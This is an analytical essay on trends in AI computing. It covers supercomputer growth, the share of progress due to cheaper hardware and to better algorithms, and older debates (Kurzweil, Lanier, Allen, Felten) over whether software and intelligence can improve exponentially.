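*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, counting any system of AI chips with at least 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. It fitted growth trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

| | Summit, the leader in 2019 | Colossus, the leader in March 2025 | Yearly growth among the top ten |
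|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit FLOP per second | 3.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.5x |
| Number of AI chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 1.6x |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.9x |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 2.0x |

The speed of each chip also grew 1.6-fold a year, which accounts for about half of the growth in total speed, but the chips became more expensive too. Total speed grew 2.5-fold a year while total cost grew 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought only 32% more speed each year (2.5/1.9 = 1.32). The rest of the growth came from higher spending.

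The two machines in the table suggest an even smaller gain. Colossus is 57 times as fast as Summit and cost 35 times as much, so performance per dollar improved by about 60% in roughly six years. The fitted trend is more reliable than this comparison. Summit belongs to a US government laboratory, and Pilz and colleagues note that public projects often get larger discounts. They also think their cost estimates could be wrong by up to a factor of three.

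The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Its trends fit what is known about those runs. The speed of companies' machines, measured in whichever number format is fastest, grew about threefold a year, and the largest runs became 1.4 times as long each year. Together, these trends imply that training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year (3.0 × 1.4), which matches the growth from 2018 to 2024.

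### The decomposition

Growth rates of factors multiply, so it isn't obvious how to divide the credit among them. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If training compute grows fivefold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, the share of growth due to cheaper hardware is

ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 0.336 / 1.609 ≈ 21%

The other factors together must have grown by 5/1.4, or about 3.6x a year. This is close to Epoch AI's independent estimate that training costs rise 3.5x a year. The cost of a run depends on how much hardware it uses and for how long. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, so spending on hardware must account for about 2.5x.

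| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.4x | 0.34 | 21% |
| Money spent on hardware | 2.5x | 0.92 | 57% |
| Share of life used | 1.4x | 0.34 | 21% |
| Utilisation (remainder) | 1.02x | 0.02 | 1% |
| Training compute | 5x | 1.61 | 100% |

The middle rows are less certain than they look. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about threefold without the models trained on Google's own chips, whose costs are harder to estimate. Epoch AI found that utilisation grew about 1.1-fold a year, but studied only 22 models. These uncertainties don't affect the share of computing growth that comes from cheaper hardware, which depends only on the first and last rows. The next table shows that share recalculated with other rates.

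| Rates used | Training compute | Price-performance | Share due to cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's longer-run hardware trend | 5x | 1.35x | 19% |
| Epoch AI's average for chips sold, 2023–2025 | 5x | 1.49x | 25% |
| Ends of Epoch AI's intervals, lowest share | 6x | 1.36x | 17% |
| Ends of Epoch AI's intervals, highest share | 4x | 1.66x | 37% |
| Pilz and colleagues, with runs 1.4x longer each year | 3.5x | 1.32x | 22% |
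| Kurzweil's 2024 data, doubling in 16 months | 5x | 1.68x | 32% |
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula, doubling in 11 months | 5x | 2.13x | 47% |

On the most likely figures, cheaper hardware therefore accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the growth. Even if price-performance had accelerated as Kurzweil expected in 2001, cheaper hardware would have accounted for less than half.

Epoch AI also breaks down the growth since 2018 into physical factors, attributing about two fifths to more chips, a third to longer training and the remaining quarter or so to faster chips. The share from faster chips is similar to the share from cheaper hardware, but they measure different things, because a chip can be faster without giving more speed per dollar.

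These shares don't show why spending grew, and developers surely spent some of the extra money because computing had become cheaper. But for falling prices to explain all of the extra spending, a 1.4-fold gain in computing per dollar would have to cause a fivefold increase in use. That requires an elasticity of demand of ln 5 / ln 1.4, or 4.8, whereas Quiggin puts the long-run value for computing near 1. Pilz and colleagues give a more plausible explanation, in which systems such as GPT-3 showed that AI could make money, investors paid for larger machines, and the resulting better models attracted more users and investment.

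Cheaper hardware accounts for more of the growth in computing power across the industry as a whole than in the largest training runs. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Hardware performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year, which accounts for 44% of that growth. The largest training runs have grown faster than total supply because a few developers have concentrated more chips on single runs and kept them running for longer.

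### What happens when the other factors stop growing

Training compute is the product of spending, price-performance, training time and utilisation, so its exponential growth rate is the sum of theirs. If only price-performance keeps improving, at 1.4x a year, and the other three level off, training compute would take about two years to double, compared with five months now. A tenfold increase would take almost seven years, compared with 17 months on the recent trend.

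Traditional supercomputers suggest how fast computing grows when the growth comes mostly from cheaper hardware. Their budgets came largely from governments and rose slowly. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance of the fastest machine on the Top500 list, the standard ranking of supercomputers, grew by 1.45x a year between 1994 and 2023. That is close to the growth in hardware price-performance.

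Utilisation has the clearest ceiling. Pilz and colleagues assume an average of 40%, and from there it can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most, ever. Training time has a softer limit, because a developer who starts a run early commits to older chips and methods. Suppose that a run must end on a fixed date and lasts *d* years, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*. The useful output is then proportional to

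d · e^(−g·d)

For a given finish date, a longer training run has more time to compute but must start earlier, with older hardware and algorithms. The best length is d = 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI uses 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithmic progress, so g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.40 and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If developers then stop lengthening their runs and don't buy extra chips to compensate, growth in training compute will fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

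Spending has no fixed ceiling, but it can run into shortages of electricity, chips or money. The growth that remains depends on which of them runs short:

| What stops growing | What can still raise computing | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Price-performance | 1.35x to 1.49x |
| Electricity | Energy efficiency | 1.34x |
| Number of chips | Speed per chip | 1.4x to 1.6x |

### Electricity, chips and money

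Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main constraint. If their trends continued to June 2030, the leading machine would have two million chips, its hardware would cost $200 billion, and it would need 9 GW of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought industry could supply the chips and the money, but that a single site of this size would face severe trouble with permits and equipment. Developers can avoid part of this problem by splitting a training run among several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have done.

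Data centre construction has kept up so far. The extrapolation was for the leading machine to reach the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in June 2026 and one million a year later. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, lists xAI's Colossus 2 at about 1.5 million, which is ahead of schedule if the two counts are comparable. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, and one that size takes about two years to build. Electricity is a small share of the cost. Training Grok 4 used 310 GWh, worth between $25 million and $62 million at the prices Epoch AI assumes. Developers can therefore afford to pay far more for power, and the difficulty is getting enough of it connected in time.

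The supply of chips depends on more than the transistors that Moore's law describes. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The processors themselves were not a bottleneck. Such shortages make the effects of price and spending hard to separate, because extra money raises prices when it can't raise output. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, even though newer chips offered more performance per dollar.

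Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending by all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output. This spending was taking up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. If AI capital spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would exceed today's world output in less than nine years, so the growth has to slow well before then.

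### What could postpone the slowdown

Leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If two companies started with a 20% share and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. Continued fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

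Revenue growth is the best reason to think the money will last longer than sceptics expect. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Reuters, citing one source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Growth like this pays for a lot of hardware, but it only postpones the limit, because revenue can't outgrow the economy indefinitely either.

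Efficiency gains can also let the same hardware do more work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, but the index is new. Such gains help most with running models. Better algorithms matter for training too, but they belong to the software side of the argument.

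Computing would at first keep growing quickly even if spending on AI chips stopped growing. By the end of 2025, the world had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, two thirds of them that year. Suppose buyers then held annual spending constant, price-performance kept rising by 49% a year, and nobody retired old chips. Total computing would double in 2026, then grow by 74% in 2027 and 63% in 2028, and its growth rate would gradually approach 49% a year.

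## Whether software improves as fast as hardware

AI developers have vastly more computing power than they had a decade ago, but they also need software that can use it. Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that human-level AI would require both the right hardware and the right software. His critics replied that software improves far more slowly than chips, and one thought software was getting worse. For years both sides argued mostly from examples. More recently, researchers have measured how quickly AI methods improve. By most of their estimates, the methods have improved faster than chips, although the estimates differ enormously.

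### Lanier's laptop

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, that software seemed to follow a reverse Moore's law, with programs becoming slower and more bloated as processors got faster. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later, on a much faster laptop, he had to leave it running overnight.

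Lanier gives several causes. One is that in many algorithms the work grows faster than the data. Suppose a program compares every file with every other file, so that its work grows with the square of the number of files. If a new laptop is 100 times as fast and holds 100 times as many files, the program has 10,000 times as much to do and takes 100 times as long, so a one-hour job takes about four days. Hardware also improves unevenly, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks. Finally, Lanier calls software "brittle", meaning that a small mismatch makes it fail completely. Large programs accumulate old code that doesn't quite fit together, and programmers rushing to release new versions have little time to tidy it up.

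The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the newer laptop held far more files and the program had more work to do. Lanier also grants that speech recognition and translation had improved. But he is right about the overheads. When work grows faster than data, a chip that is 100 times as fast can't handle 100 times as much data in the same time. A better algorithm can make that possible, and it matters more as the problem gets larger.

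In a follow-up, *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2001) made a narrower claim that is harder to dispute: the fact that computers are getting bigger and faster doesn't mean computer science is improving exponentially. He also suspected Kurzweil of choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could draw a line from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the time and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

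Kurzweil answered him in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He wrote that in 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition package that had a 1,000-word vocabulary, needed three hours of training and couldn't recognize continuous speech. By the time of his reply, $50 bought one that had a 100,000-word vocabulary, needed five minutes of training and could recognize continuous speech. But the newer package also ran on a much faster computer, and software gets cheaper when more people buy it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the improvement in methods.

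Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of hardware doubled about every year. His evidence was that three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. That is roughly a tenfold gain, or a doubling every seven or eight years, close to his estimate. At his rates, hardware improves a thousandfold in a decade and programmers become about three times as productive. He therefore accepted that software improves much more slowly than hardware, and disputed only the claim that it does not improve.

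He may have conceded too much, because productivity measures how quickly people write programs, while AI capability depends on how well the programs work. His answer on brittleness has held up better. He pointed out that programmers don't have to write all of a system's complexity by hand, since methods such as neural networks organise themselves from examples. In today's language models, most of the complexity is in the weights, which are set by training, and the code that runs them is comparatively short.

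### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a different reason to expect software to improve slowly. They thought that writing software with human-level intelligence would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which they expected to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they argue that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They also argue that breakthroughs come irregularly and are hard to forecast.

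AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that none of three ways to get the software would succeed by 2045: understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They argued that copying the brain would still require understanding it, because even a perfect scan leaves out how the parts behave. As for building from scratch, they saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially. AI Impacts comments that these claims about the pace of research are the controversial part, and that settling them would require comparable measures of progress, which the article doesn't offer.

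The complexity brake matches the case in Kurzweil's model that he didn't work through. In that case, each advance is harder to find than the last, but exponentially growing effort can still keep progress exponential. Money and computing for AI have grown exponentially since Allen and Greaves wrote, so the brake could be real without visibly slowing progress as long as budgets keep rising.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and ignored his 2005 book, which he wrote partly to answer the charge that software is "stuck in the mud". He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as they suppose, because its design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes compressed. This answer is weak because a short set of instructions can build something that takes a very long time to understand,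 particularly when the instructions work only inside a growing organism.

Two AI researchers had already debated a related question, whether AI systems would repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpassed people. Drew McDermott of Yale criticised this idea, among other parts of Kurzweil's case, in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Repeated improvement need not lead that far. If each round yields half the gain of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. Ben Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) that McDermott's arguments against self-improvement were unconvincing. But he also thought Kurzweil's route to human-level AI, emulating the brain, was only one plausible route. Goertzel's alternative was AI that doesn't resemble a human mind and learns by acting in virtual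 worlds.

Since then, developers have built AI systems by training large neural networks, which only loosely resemble biology, on text. They did not emulate brains or rely mainly on virtual worlds. This makes the complexity brake a much weaker objection, because it applies best to neuroscience. It also undermines Kurzweil's favourite reason for expecting the software on time, which was that brain scanners were improving exponentially.

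### From 82 years to one minute

Kurzweil's best evidence in his reply to Allen came from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The report describes a production-planning problem studied by Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin. It is a linear programming problem, which means finding the quantities that give the best total, such as the highest profit, within limits such as the hours available on each machine. Every relationship in the problem must be a simple proportion. According to the report, as quoted in StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011), the problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003.

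| Source of the speed-up, 1988–2003 | Total | Per year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster processors | about 1,000x | 1.6x | 10 |
| Better algorithms | about 43,000x | 2.0x | 15 |
| Both together | about 43 million x | 3.2x | 25 |

Measured in doublings, algorithms contributed about 60% of the progress. People often read the figures as showing that algorithms contributed 43 times as much as processors, but comparing doublings makes more sense because the two factors multiply. For fifteen years, one kind of software improved faster than the chips it ran on, which is enough to refute the idea that software always lags.

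StorageMojo, a blog about data storage, called the council's optimism "wishful thinking". It argues that a faster chip speeds up almost every program, while a better algorithm helps only with the problem it solves. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out that the council's conclusion rested on data about linear solvers alone. To test how typical that example is, they collected the history of 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family consists of all the algorithms that solve the same problem exactly, such as sorting a list. For each family, they calculated how much the number of steps had fallen and compared the yearly gain with the improvement in processors from 1978 to 2017.

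Nearly half of the families had barely improved at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone found a way to avoid a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. The results for the rest depend heavily on that size:

| Size of the problem | Typical yearly gain (median family) | Families that improved faster than hardware |
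|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

This is the converse of Lanier's point about overheads. If an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes n, the new one needs a thousandth as many steps for a thousand items and a billionth as many for a billion. The typical family of algorithms overtook hardware only once problems reached about a trillion items. Sherry and Thompson also found that algorithms tend to improve in large, rare jumps, while chips improve smoothly. They count theoretical steps, which can overstate progress by including methods that nobody uses. Some of the fastest known ways of multiplying matrices are impractical because of large constant factors, which these step counts leave out. But where Sherry and Thompson could check the constant factors, they had rarely grown.

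Even a complete survey of exact algorithms wouldn't settle whether software for intelligence improves as fast as hardware, because a speed-up measures how much faster a known solution has become. For most of what people do with their minds, no solution was known in 1988. A program existed then that would have found the best production plan in 82 years, but none could have held an ordinary conversation, however long it ran.

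Optimisation also has a right answer that anyone can check, so researchers can compare two methods by time alone. The council conceded that its other examples, such as speech recognition, translation and chess, had improved as much in quality as in speed and were hard to quantify. The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes the computer scientist Edward Lazowska conceding the same about non-numerical tasks. He nevertheless took recent progress in language understanding, speech and vision as evidence that algorithms were doing just as well on those tasks.

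### Speech recognition

Speech recognition was Kurzweil's favourite example of how technology accelerates, since he had started a speech recognition company in 1982. It was an awkward example to choose in 2011, because *Rest in Peas* (2010), a widely read essay by Robert Fortner, had declared speech recognition dead. According to Fortner, the accuracy of programs that transcribe unrestricted conversation levelled off at about 80% in 2001, and adding data or computing made no difference. People recognise up to 98% of words, so the programs were making about ten times as many mistakes as people.

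Fortner thought the earlier progress had come mainly from faster computers and more text. The core method, which dated from the 1950s and 1960s, guessed words using statistics on which sounds and words tend to occur together. It could pick "serve as the inspiration" over "serve as the installation" because people write the former more often. He argued that such statistics had reached their limit and that programs would have to understand meaning to improve further. A post on the economics blog Econlib (2010) cited the stall as proof that raw computing power can't solve complex problems, and as evidence against Kurzweil.

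The industry disagreed. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called the essay poorly informed and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly to the moon. Fortner's evidence also has a gap after 2002, because the US standards institute whose tests he relies on stopped testing conversational speech. For the rest of the decade, he has mainly a 2006 check by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, which found no change.

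If the stall was real, better hardware did not lower the error rate between 2001 and 2010, even though the computing that a dollar bought grew between 20-fold and 100-fold, depending on whose doubling time one uses.

Error rates in speech recognition then fell quickly. Around 2010, several groups began using a neural network of many layers for the part of the program that matches sounds to speech. In 2011, researchers at Microsoft reported that this cut errors on a standard test of telephone conversations by about a third. In 2016, another Microsoft team reported an error rate of about 6% on such a test, roughly the same as professional transcribers. Recordings with background noise or unfamiliar accents remained harder.

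The outcome partly supports both sides. The critics were right that more computing did little for the old method. In 1995, Levinson had argued in *Speech recognition technology* that small improvements would never close the gap with people and that the field needed a revolution in its thinking. Kurzweil's defenders can say that large neural networks are impractical without cheap, fast processors, so the new method needed the hardware that had seemed useless during the stall. Fortner was wrong about what the new method would have to be, because the networks were another statistical technique and nobody had to give them a theory of meaning first.

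It is hard to predict from hardware trends when software will improve. Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* recalls that in 2010, the same year as Fortner's obituary for speech recognition, the journalist Matt Thompson predicted that automatic transcription would soon be "fast, free, and decent". Thompson came much closer to the truth, but both men were looking at the same price-performance curve, and neither could have used it to tell who was right.

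### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually compare software progress with hardware progress by tracking how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance as methods improve. Suppose training a model to a certain score took 10^20 FLOP with 2015 methods and 10^19 with 2020 methods. Algorithmic progress over those five years was then a factor of ten, which helps the developer as much as a tenfold drop in the price of computing.

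Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was an early, broad comparison of gains from algorithms and hardware. She wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The domains ranged from factoring large numbers and playing board games to machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that most of the algorithmic gains had come in small steps. The data were noisy, and chess ratings, for example, rise with both better programs and faster computers, so measuring each one's contribution takes careful experiments.

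In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the method to AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012 and convinced many researchers that such networks worked. By 2019, developers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times less computing, a gain of 1.7x a year. Hernandez and Brown calculated that Moore's law would have given only an 11x gain over the same seven years.

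Language models were harder to compare, because they varied so much in size and training data that few of them reached exactly the same level. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), therefore fitted a formula to data from 230 models. The formula uses a model's size, its training data and the year's methods to predict how well the model guesses the next word. They used it to calculate how much computing each year's methods would need to reach a given level, and found that this amount fell by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years, or 3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the range as roughly 2 to 6 a year.

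If the computing needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of three each year, it halves in less than eight months. Price-performance for AI chips grows about 1.4x a year, which means it doubles in about two years, and Kurzweil put the doubling time of software productivity at six years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that methods can improve so fast because developers can use a better training algorithm in their next run, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured. It adds that finding better algorithms is intellectual work, which AI itself may take over relatively early.

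### Why the estimates disagree

Newer estimates are mostly higher and much less certain. Ho and colleagues returned to the problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), this time with a capability score that combines the results of many benchmarks. They model the score as

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where *k* measures how much extra computing helps and *b* is the quality of a model's algorithms. They estimate *k* from families of related models, use it to calculate *b* for every model, and then see how fast *b* has risen. Their central value for *k* is 0.168, so ten times as much computing adds about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. If capability is to stay the same while *b* rises by that amount, the logarithm of computing has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. Computing itself then falls by a factor of e^1.77, which is about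 6.

The central estimate is 6x a year, but the three families of models gave results from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x, which is far faster than any trend in hardware. The range is so wide because the estimate is an exponential of a ratio. If *k* were half as large and *b* rose at the same rate, the estimate would jump from 6x to 34x. In practice *b* would rise faster too, because gains no longer attributed to computing would have to be attributed to algorithms.

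The result also depends on which models the researchers follow. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. A researcher at MIRI followed the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computing so far, and got between 16x and 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. These figures describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing result with less computing. Catching up is easier than leading because latecomers know that the result is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one, which saves them computing that the large model's developer had to use.

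| Study | Fixed level of performance | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text | 3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Combined benchmark score | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | Combined benchmark score | 9x (3x to 40x) |
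| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Catching up with an earlier model | 16x to 60x |

The tasks also differ. How well a model predicts text depends mostly on its main training run, while benchmark scores also depend on later stages, such as training in step-by-step reasoning, which have improved a lot since 2023. In the formula above, *b* includes everything that training compute doesn't explain, including better data, longer thinking before each answer, and any training specifically for the benchmarks, which raises scores without making the model more capable in general. For these reasons the highest figures are probably a poor guide to how fast the leading models improve, though they may still be a good guide to how soon an existing ability becomes cheap.

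The most serious challenge to all these numbers comes from Gundlach and colleagues. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they tried to reproduce the progress by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Earlier research implied a total gain of about 22,000x, but they measured only 7.9x at the level of performance a modern network reaches with 10^15 FLOP. They concluded that the missing progress exists only in large models.

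Most of the measured gain from software comes from one invention, the transformer. Until 2017, the usual network for language was the LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer, which nearly all language models now use, processes all the words of a passage together. Its advantage is modest at small scale but grows as training runs get larger. At the scale of 2023's models, switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain, counted in doublings. Most of the rest comes from discovering how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data.

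*Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the transformer with a gain of only 7x, or about a fifth of the total, though it warned that this might be too low if transformers made further growth in computing worthwhile. It also found no clear slowdown after the transformer's release, which suggests that other improvements continued. The two studies can't both be right about the transformer's share. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of experiments, while the earlier study had to infer the effect from models that differed in many ways at once.

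Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law. Lanier's complaint therefore holds up fairly well for small models. For the largest models, software has improved far more than hardware, which is consistent with Sherry and Thompson's finding that better algorithms help most on the biggest problems.

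### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine hardware and software into one number called effective compute. It is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. It estimates how much compute the model would have needed with the reference year's methods. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a training run that needs 10,000 H100 chips at the start would need about 1,100 two years later. A developer who still uses all 10,000 would have nine times the effective compute without buying more chips.

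The same calculation can compare Grok 4 with GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier and used about a 24th of the training compute. At 3x a year, algorithms improved by a factor of 3^(28/12), or about 13, in the meantime. If both developers used the best methods of their day, Grok 4 had 24 × 13, or about 310, times the effective compute. The result is very sensitive to the rate:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over 28 months | Effective compute of Grok 4 relative to GPT-4 |
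|---|---|---|
| 1x (no progress) | 1x | 24x |
| 3x | 13x | 310x |
| 6x | 65x | 1,600x |
| 50x | 9,200x | 220,000x |

The first and last rows give the two ends of the range of rates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Those two rates, compounded for little more than two years, produce results that differ by a factor of about 9,000, so readers need to know which rate a forecast in effective compute assumes.

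Cheaper hardware accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of the growth in training compute, and its share of total progress is even smaller when algorithmic improvements are included. The shares below come from the logarithms of the growth rates, with training compute growing 5x a year and hardware price-performance 1.4x.

| Source of growth in effective compute | If algorithms improve 3x a year | If algorithms improve 6x a year |
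|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 12% | 10% |
| More spending, longer runs and higher utilisation | 47% | 37% |
| Better algorithms | 41% | 53% |
| Total growth per year | 15x | 30x |

Kurzweil's curve thus covers about a tenth of the growth in effective compute. Adjusted for better algorithms, the computing that a dollar buys has grown about 4.2x a year (1.4 × 3), faster than the 2.1x a year that his 2001 formula gives for price-performance in 2023. Nobody could have read this faster growth off his chart, though a defender could count it in his favour, because the formula and its brain estimate both count calculations and leave out better algorithms.

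Effective compute treats hardware and algorithms as independent, which is a weakness if Gundlach and colleagues are right that they aren't. Suppose the advantage of modern methods over old ones doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. Then a developer who discovers nothing new, but whose training runs grow 5x a year, would still appear to make algorithmic progress of 1.6x a year, because larger runs make better use of existing methods. If training compute grew only 1.4x a year, from cheaper chips alone, this part of the progress would fall to 1.1x. A slowdown in spending would therefore reduce both the growth in computing that developers can afford and the apparent progress of their software.

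## How much performance more computing buys

The computing used to train AI has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms let developers get more out of each unit. In several fields where researchers have measured the effect, each tenfold increase in computing adds a roughly fixed amount to performance, so exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains. Sceptics of the singularity base much of their case on this finding.

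### Three decades of chess ratings

Chess offers unusually long records, because players have numerical ratings that apply equally to people and machines. The Elo rating, which chess officials adopted from Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a player who is *d* rating points ahead, the usual formula is

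expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten published a chart of computer chess Elo ratings since the 1980s on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. The ratings rose in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year, even though computers became exponentially faster and, by Felten's account, chess algorithms also improved exponentially. He knew that a different rating scale could turn the line into an exponential curve, but he thought Elo was the natural choice because chess federations had long used it to classify human players.

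The way chess programs work explains much of the pattern. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn. A program that looks four moves ahead must evaluate 10^4 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must evaluate 10^6. Looking one more move ahead therefore takes ten times as much computing.

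Felten also expected the line to flatten soon, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) gives the example of a program that errs in 1% of positions, in games of fifty moves a side. It makes one mistake every two games on average, so it plays at least half its games perfectly. Even if it only draws those games and loses the rest, it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which puts it no more than about 200 rating points behind. Felten cited research that put perfect play near 3,600, when the best programs were rated 3,400 to 3,500.

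Linear progress was still enough to make chess programs much stronger than the best human players. Thompson and colleagues give the best program of July 2021 a rating of 3,547, which is 665 points above the highest rating any person had reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 2% of the points against it.

### Felten's argument about self-improvement

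Felten was mainly interested in the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design an even better machine, which could design a better one still. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the designer's intelligence *I*, then

dI/dt = k · I

and intelligence grows exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that the rate rose only with the logarithm of intelligence:

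dI/dt = k · log I

Intelligence at time *T* then grows roughly like T · log T, barely faster than a straight line. This is because T · log T has derivative log T + 1 and logarithm log T + log log T, which are nearly the same for large *T*.

The table compares the two cases for a machine that starts at 10 units of intelligence and at first gains one unit a year.

| | Rate proportional to log *I* | Rate proportional to *I* |
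|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain at 10 units | 1 | 1 |
| Yearly gain at 100 units | 2 | 10 |
| Yearly gain at 1,000 units | 3 | 100 |
| Time to go from 10 to 1,000 units | about 395 years | about 46 years |

Felten admitted we can't know which case applies. He found the chess-like case very plausible and thought the burden of proof was on people who predict an explosion. That is a fair standard to apply to Good, who had called the explosion unquestionable.

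But diminishing returns like those in chess don't rule out an explosion. Suppose that a machine's rating *R* rises with the logarithm of its effective compute, and that better machines speed up the growth of effective compute, making its annual percentage growth proportional to *R*. Then *R* grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. An explosion depends on how much a better designer speeds up the growth of effective compute, and chess programs provide no evidence on that because they don't design anything.

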